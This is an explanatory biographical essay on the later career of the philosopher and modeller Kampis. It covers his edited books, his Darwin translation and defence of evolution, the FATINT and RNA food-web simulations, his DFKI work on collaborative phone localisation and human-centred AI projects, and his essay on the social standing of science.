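The philosopher Michael Stöltzner recalled in his 2005 protest letter that he and Kampis had obtained about 20,000 euros from an Austrian-Hungarian fund for a three-year collaboration between the department and the Institute Vienna Circle. One result was *Appraising Lakatos: Mathematics, Methodology, and the Man* (2002), Kampis's first large editorial project in these years, with Stöltzner and Ladislav Kvasz as co-editors.

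Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) left Hungary after the 1956 uprising and became one of the leading philosophers of science in London. He held that mathematics grows as people propose proofs, find counterexamples and repair what they had. He wanted to judge whole scientific research programmes instead of single theories, by whether they keep predicting new facts or only explain away their failures. The volume also has 22 pages of documentation arranged by Gábor Kutrovátz, a colleague from the department.

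Kampis and Gábor Forrai edited the next book, *Intentionality: Past and Future* (2005), which came from a conference they had organised at the University of Miskolc in 2003. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way a thought or sentence is about something. It was also the subject of Kampis's habilitation lecture, and it is close to the question of how symbols get their meaning, which he had taken up in his 1991 book.

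In 2009 he organised the tenth European Conference on Artificial Life in Budapest with the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. He was an unlikely host, given what he had written about novelty in computer programs in his 1991 book. He and Szathmáry edited the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial Life: Darwin Meets von Neumann*, with István Karsai, a biologist at East Tennessee State University.

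Kampis put together the March 2002 issue of *Magyar Tudomány* on philosophy in Hungary for a general academic readership. Five authors each presented one way of doing philosophy. Kampis left the philosophy of science to Márta Fehér and wrote the essay on naturalism, the view that philosophy should be continuous with the natural sciences. In his introduction, he doubts that philosophy has a single task and concludes that it is therefore hard to say when philosophy is done well.

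A free textbook, *Bevezetés a tudományfilozófiába* ("Introduction to the Philosophy of Science"), preserves the department's teaching. László Ropolyi edited it and wrote it with Gulyás, Kampis and colleagues (2013). It covers the philosophy of science from the Vienna Circle and Karl Popper through Thomas Kuhn and Lakatos to sociological and postmodern accounts. One chapter is about measuring research by its publications and citations, with a case study of Hungarian institutions. Kampis, Soós and Gulyás had published on that subject in 2011, so they probably wrote some of this chapter.

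### Darwin in Hungarian

Kampis also translated *On the Origin of Species* into Hungarian. The bookseller Panta Rhei's page *Charles Darwin* lists the book as a new translation with an introductory study by him. He says on his homepage that it won a translator's prize, which he doesn't name.

Shortly before it came out, he gave a seminar in the department to persuade his colleagues that the book is modern and worth reading. According to the abstract in Szabo's *Tudomanyfilozofia szeminarium*, he planned to reconstruct Darwin's argument and clean it up where it mixes generalising from cases with deducing from principles. He also planned to show where Darwin anticipated much later disputes, and to explain why this is not hindsight. Anyone interested in Darwin's mistakes could discuss them during the break.

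He also defended evolution in public, on television and at science events. In *Újra győz az evolúcióelmélet?* ("Does the Theory of Evolution Win Again?"), a recording of a May 2006 lecture, Kampis (2014) separates the facts that show evolution happened from the theory that connects them. He made his case most fully in an article in the December 2008 issue of *Magyar Tudomány*. Csányi, by then the journal's editor-in-chief, had arranged a one-off debate there on intelligent design, the claim that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. He had published one of the idea's Hungarian advocates alongside its critics.

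Kampis concedes that although we are sure evolution happened, we do not know how, cannot prove it, and cannot refute most of the alternatives. He then argues that this matters little, because science depends on evidence, not proof. Fossils, genetics, embryology and the geography of species support one another like the threads of a net, and a critic would have to tear nearly all of it. He also argues that being impossible to refute does not count in a claim's favor, since nobody can refute the idea that the outside world is an illusion, yet nobody believes it for that reason.

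This defends evolution better than insisting that it is proven, because it removes the basis for the complaint that evolution is "only a theory". Kampis is less reliable on the flagellum, the whip-like tail with which some single cells swim, which advocates of intelligent design like to cite. He answers that it arose when a larger cell merged with a spiral-shaped bacterium. Most biologists do not accept that hypothesis, and it concerns the tails of complex cells, while the advocates' favourite example is the bacterial flagellum.

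## What has he done in simulation and at DFKI, and what is his position now?

By the time Kampis defended Darwin's theory in *Magyar Tudomány* in 2008, he had been simulating evolution for about six years, mostly with his former student László Gulyás. They published the main article from this work, "Full Body: The Importance of the Phenotype in Evolution", in the journal *Artificial Life* the same year. His publication list includes a first version from a 2006 workshop in Bloomington, Indiana.

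An organism's phenotype is its body and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. In *Food Webs From RNA Structures*, slides from his Fulbright stay in Indiana, Kampis distinguishes the "fat" phenotype, which is the organism's whole physical constitution, from the "narrow" phenotype, which consists of particular traits such as size or eye colour. A simulation usually contains only a few such traits. Kampis wanted to know what the rest of the body does in evolution.

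### Organisms with growing lists of traits

The work started from a known weakness of artificial evolution. Evolving robots and programs had improved up to a certain point and then stopped, as Kampis and Gulyás (2003) point out in *Causal Structures in Embodied Systems*. They concluded that selection is only half of what makes evolution work. A new adaptation can also change how organisms affect one another, which puts them under a new kind of selection.

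Their first program gave each simulated organism a record of its traits, and the organisms fed, reproduced and died according to these records. As the population adapted, the records grew to include new sets of traits, and organisms could then begin to interact through these instead of the old ones. From 2004 Kampis and Gulyás developed FATINT, a system in which each organism is a row of numbers, one per trait, and mates with organisms similar to itself.

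An invented example shows the effect of adding a trait. Suppose two organisms can mate if the differences between their trait values add up to 5 or less. One has the traits (10, 9, 15) and the other (11, 9, 14), so the differences add up to 2 and they can mate. Then both acquire a fourth trait, with a value of 3 in the first and 20 in the second. The total rises to 19 and they can no longer mate, although none of their old traits has changed. An organism in such a world does well if enough others resemble it, and that resemblance depends on every trait the population has at the time, so no trait is good or bad by itself.

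The 2003 runs produced stable species, and some mutants escaped from them. Kampis and Gulyás concluded from the first results that evolution in a program can keep producing new selection effects. In the Indiana slides, FATINT populations organise themselves whether the list of traits stays fixed or changes. This is not very surprising when the list is fixed, because a rule that lets only similar organisms breed already favours clusters. The real test of the idea is when the list changes, because the population's own development then alters the conditions of selection.

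Kampis acknowledges the model's limits. Mating was its only function, the number of species stayed small, and other researchers criticised its reliance on sexual selection. He also calls its handling of traits "highly artificial". Either an individual passed on a trait it had acquired during its life, or a whole species changed at once.

Kampis, Gulyás and Soós (2007) also used FATINT to compare three concepts of species, in *The Species Problem in Artificial Life*. Biologists disagree about what a species is, partly because they rarely know an organism's full ancestry or everything it could breed with. In the simulated populations, the researchers knew all the lineages, phenotypes and breeding abilities.

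### Food webs from folded RNA

Kampis then stopped inventing traits by hand. With Wim de Back and others, he built an artificial ecosystem whose organisms have RNA structures as bodies. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units that folds as some units pair with others. The model gives features of the folded shapes ecological functions, which determine how the organisms interact, but it does not imitate what RNA does in a cell.

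The chain GGGAAAACCC shows why this helps. It can fold into a hairpin, with the three Gs paired to the three Cs and the four As forming a loop. If the middle G changes to an A, the middle pair is lost and the hairpin will probably fall apart, so one mutation alters both the stem and the loop. If the loop determined what an organism could eat and the stem how well it avoided being eaten, no mutation could improve its diet without some risk to its defences. Such trade-offs follow from the folding, so the modeller does not have to program them one by one.

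Kampis reports that complex food webs emerged in a series of experiments, and he concludes that rich interactions between phenotypes "might be sufficient" to generate complex ecosystems. He is right to hedge, because much simpler models without evolution also reproduce several statistics of real food webs. Producing a realistic web is therefore weak evidence that real ones arose in this way.

Kampis also worked on more conventional ecological questions with the biologist István Karsai. In 2011 they reported that connected fragments of habitat help species to coexist stably, probably because a species that dies out in one fragment can return from another, while the gaps between them prevent a predator or competitor from taking over everywhere at once. In 2016 they and a third author published an agent-based study of how fire affects an abstract forest. Large simulations of this kind need a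 lot of computing power, and between 2008 and 2010 Kampis, Gulyás and de Back published several papers on templates for spreading one simulation over many machines.

### What the simulations mean for his earlier claim

Kampis had argued in 1991 that living systems change in ways no program can reproduce. FATINT is an ordinary program, but its list of variables changes during the run, which is the feature he had used to distinguish component-systems from mechanisms. He was aware of the connection, and on one slide he labels this part of FATINT the "NC or SMS element". NC stands for niche construction, the way organisms alter their own conditions of selection, and SMS presumably stands for self-modifying system.

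The slides contain the material for a reconciliation, though neither they nor the 2003 article offers one explicitly. Kampis adopts the motto that we do not understand what we cannot build, and he separates sufficient from necessary conditions. On that basis, a program need not be alive or match everything that happens in nature to show that changing traits are enough to produce new selection pressures.

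This works if the 1991 claim was only about what a modeller can list beforehand, but it does not support the stronger claim. By the book's standard, whatever appears in FATINT was already implicit in its code, which includes the rule for adding traits, so the new selection effects of 2003 would not be new. Kampis would have to give up either that standard or the main result of his simulations. RNA does not remove the difficulty, because a program can also predict a fold for any chain it is given.

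### Phones that correct one another

In 2012 Kampis joined DFKI part-time as a senior research fellow in the embedded intelligence group in Kaiserslautern. The group's head, Paul Lukowicz, works on computing with sensors that people wear or carry. Kampis brought experience in simulating many interacting agents. Since 2017 he has also taught a course on agent-based modelling at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern.

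On his homepage, Kampis lists a 2015 article with Lukowicz and two others in the *Journal of Computational Science*, which presents mathematical and simulation models of "collaborative localization". Where satellite positioning is poor, for example inside a station, a phone can estimate its position by starting from a known point, counting steps and recording turns. Small errors accumulate with each step. But two people who meet are in almost the same place, so their phones can exchange estimates and improve both.

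How much the phones gain depends on how uncertain each estimate was. If both have independent errors of typically 10 metres, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 7 metres. If one has an error of 10 metres and the other 5, the better estimate should count four times as much, because the weights depend on the squares of the errors. The combined error is then about 4.5 metres, so even the more accurate phone gains a little.

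Repeated meetings can stop the error from growing. Let *D* be the squared error that a phone picks up per minute of walking, and *T* the average number of minutes between meetings. Each meeting halves the squared error *v*, so meetings remove *v*/(2*T*) per minute on average. The error levels off when this equals *D*, which gives *v* = 2*DT*. If *D* is 4 square metres per minute and *T* is five minutes, *v* settles at 40 square metres, a typical error of 6.3 metres. A phone on its own would be off by 20 metres after 100 minutes, and its error would keep growing.

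That calculation assumes a very large crowd in which people keep meeting strangers. In a smaller crowd, averaging spreads the errors but leaves their sum unchanged, so the crowd's overall estimated position slowly drifts. With 200 phones, the shared error would be about 1.4 metres after 100 minutes. One phone at a known, fixed spot, such as an information desk, could limit the drift.

Friends who walk together are a harder case. After two phones average their estimates, they share an error, and comparing them again a moment later adds no information. Counting the second comparison as new evidence makes the estimates seem more certain than they are. The same mistake can happen when a third phone passes the first one's information back to it.

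This is a general problem in combining knowledge from several sources, and a 2014 conference paper presents localisation as a model case. Kampis and Lukowicz also wrote about how information spreads through a crowd from phone to phone. In a disaster the mobile network may be down or overloaded, and another paper, presented at a 2015 conference on technology for disasters, applied phone-to-phone spreading to crowd management.

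### HumanE AI Net and AI FORA

Kampis's later role at DFKI has been partly managerial. According to his teaching profile, he took part in 2019–20 in a one-year, €999,250 project to prepare an EU "flagship" on human-centred AI, meaning AI that works with people and that people can understand and correct. The EU's earlier flagships, on graphene and the human brain, had planned budgets of about a billion euros each. The EU then closed the flagship programme, but many of the project's partners continued in HumanE AI Net, a €12 million network of research centres that DFKI has coordinated since September 2020. Kampis managed the network for DFKI.

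AI FORA, which the Volkswagen Foundation funds, is closer to his own research. It compares how different countries use AI to decide who receives welfare services, and examines what the people affected consider fair. Kampis took part in the preparatory phase in 2019 and in the main phase from 2020, for which he gives a total of €149,812. His exact contribution is hard to identify. The project's 2025 and 2026 volumes thank him but do not list him as an author.

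"Using ABM and Serious Games to Create 'Better AI'", a 2024 conference paper he co-wrote, probably belongs to this project. ABM stands for agent-based modelling, and a serious game is one that people play for a purpose other than entertainment. The two methods suit the subject because they complement each other. An agent-based model can test a rule for distributing benefits on thousands of simulated applicants, but the modeller has to assume how applicants behave. A game in which real applicants and officials make the same decisions can show where those assumptions are wrong, though only for the few people who play.

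### From ethology to the AI department

When ELTE discontinued his department in 2016, Kampis returned to ethology, where he had begun in 1983. During this period he co-wrote a study of preschool children, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2021. It reports that mobile use "induces local attentional precedence", meaning that the children attend to details before the whole. Psychologists often test this with a large letter made of small ones, and most people notice the large letter first. The study also found that mobile use was associated with limited social and cognitive skills, but it did not show that mobile use caused them. Children who already find other people difficult may spend more time on a device.

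His other recent work continues the measurement of science he began with Gulyás and Sándor Soós. In papers of 2017, 2018 and 2025, Kampis and his co-authors studied computational science through its publications. They used topic modelling, which sorts texts into subjects by the words that tend to occur together, and graph theory, which treats researchers as points and their joint papers as lines. The 2025 paper covers 24 years of the field's main conference and of the *Journal of Computational Science*. Kampis belonged to this field himself and was on the journal's editorial board when he wrote his profile.

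He has changed departments again since February 2019, when he last edited his homepage and still gave ethology as his department. In March 2026, ELTE's *Staff* page listed him as a professor in the Department of Artificial Intelligence, with interests in data analysis, big data, cognitive science and philosophy of science. Gulyás is an associate professor there. Their colleague Zsolt Jurányi works on the effects of mobile devices on children, the subject of the preschool study, and on AI in assessment, the subject of AI FORA.

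His Faculty of Science page, from July 2026, nevertheless lists him under philosophy. On it, Kampis describes his interest in the philosophy of science as mainly historical, apart from induction and causality. The evidence for his DFKI post is older and comes from his teaching profile, which dates from 2020 or later and lists the post as current.

### "The New Hairdresser"

Kampis's most personal essay of these years, "Az új fodrász" ("The New Hairdresser"), is about the social standing of science. It appeared in *Tudomány* (2020), an issue of Magyar Filozófiai Szemle on science and society. The title comes from an image of the scientist as once a harmless fool in a cap and bells and now a hairdresser whose grand customer tells him to do a good job. Kampis remarks that it is hard to impress computing students when capable third-years already earn more than their teacher.

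He argues that the prestige of science in the twentieth century was an accident of history. War and then the Cold War made governments willing to fund almost any research. As a young man he read the acknowledgements in papers from the early 1960s and found the army thanked everywhere, even in theoretical biology. Then the Americans reached the Moon and the Soviets gave up trying. By his figures, 60,000 to 70,000 American researchers and technicians were out of work by the mid-1970s.

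In the philosophical part of the essay, Kampis considers whether a society has a duty to do science at all. He observes that Kant's ethics forbids lying and killing but does not command anyone to understand the world. The Romans built an empire without organised research. He therefore sees no basis for condemning a society that decides to spend its money on other things.

A society needs scientific knowledge to protect its members from epidemics, but this need justifies only research that serves a purpose beyond the research itself, which puts scientists in the same position as the hairdresser. Kampis does not tell scientists to resent this. He thinks taxpayers are entitled to know what they are paying for, and he calls the opposite attitude, that the state should hand over the money and ask no questions, "scientific Bolshevism".

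In the first year of the pandemic, Kampis cited forecasts of a 20% fall in output and expected them to get worse, but the EU's economy shrank by only about 6% in 2020. He was more accurate about research money, which he expected to go to large fields that promise concrete results, such as artificial intelligence, rather than to philosophy.

Kampis mentions AI only once more in the essay, in a footnote on the decades of AI research behind a phone's speech recognition and route planning. He does not discuss AI risk or alignment in the essay, on his homepage or in his profiles, and the aims of HumanE AI Net and AI FORA are not evidence of his own views on these subjects.
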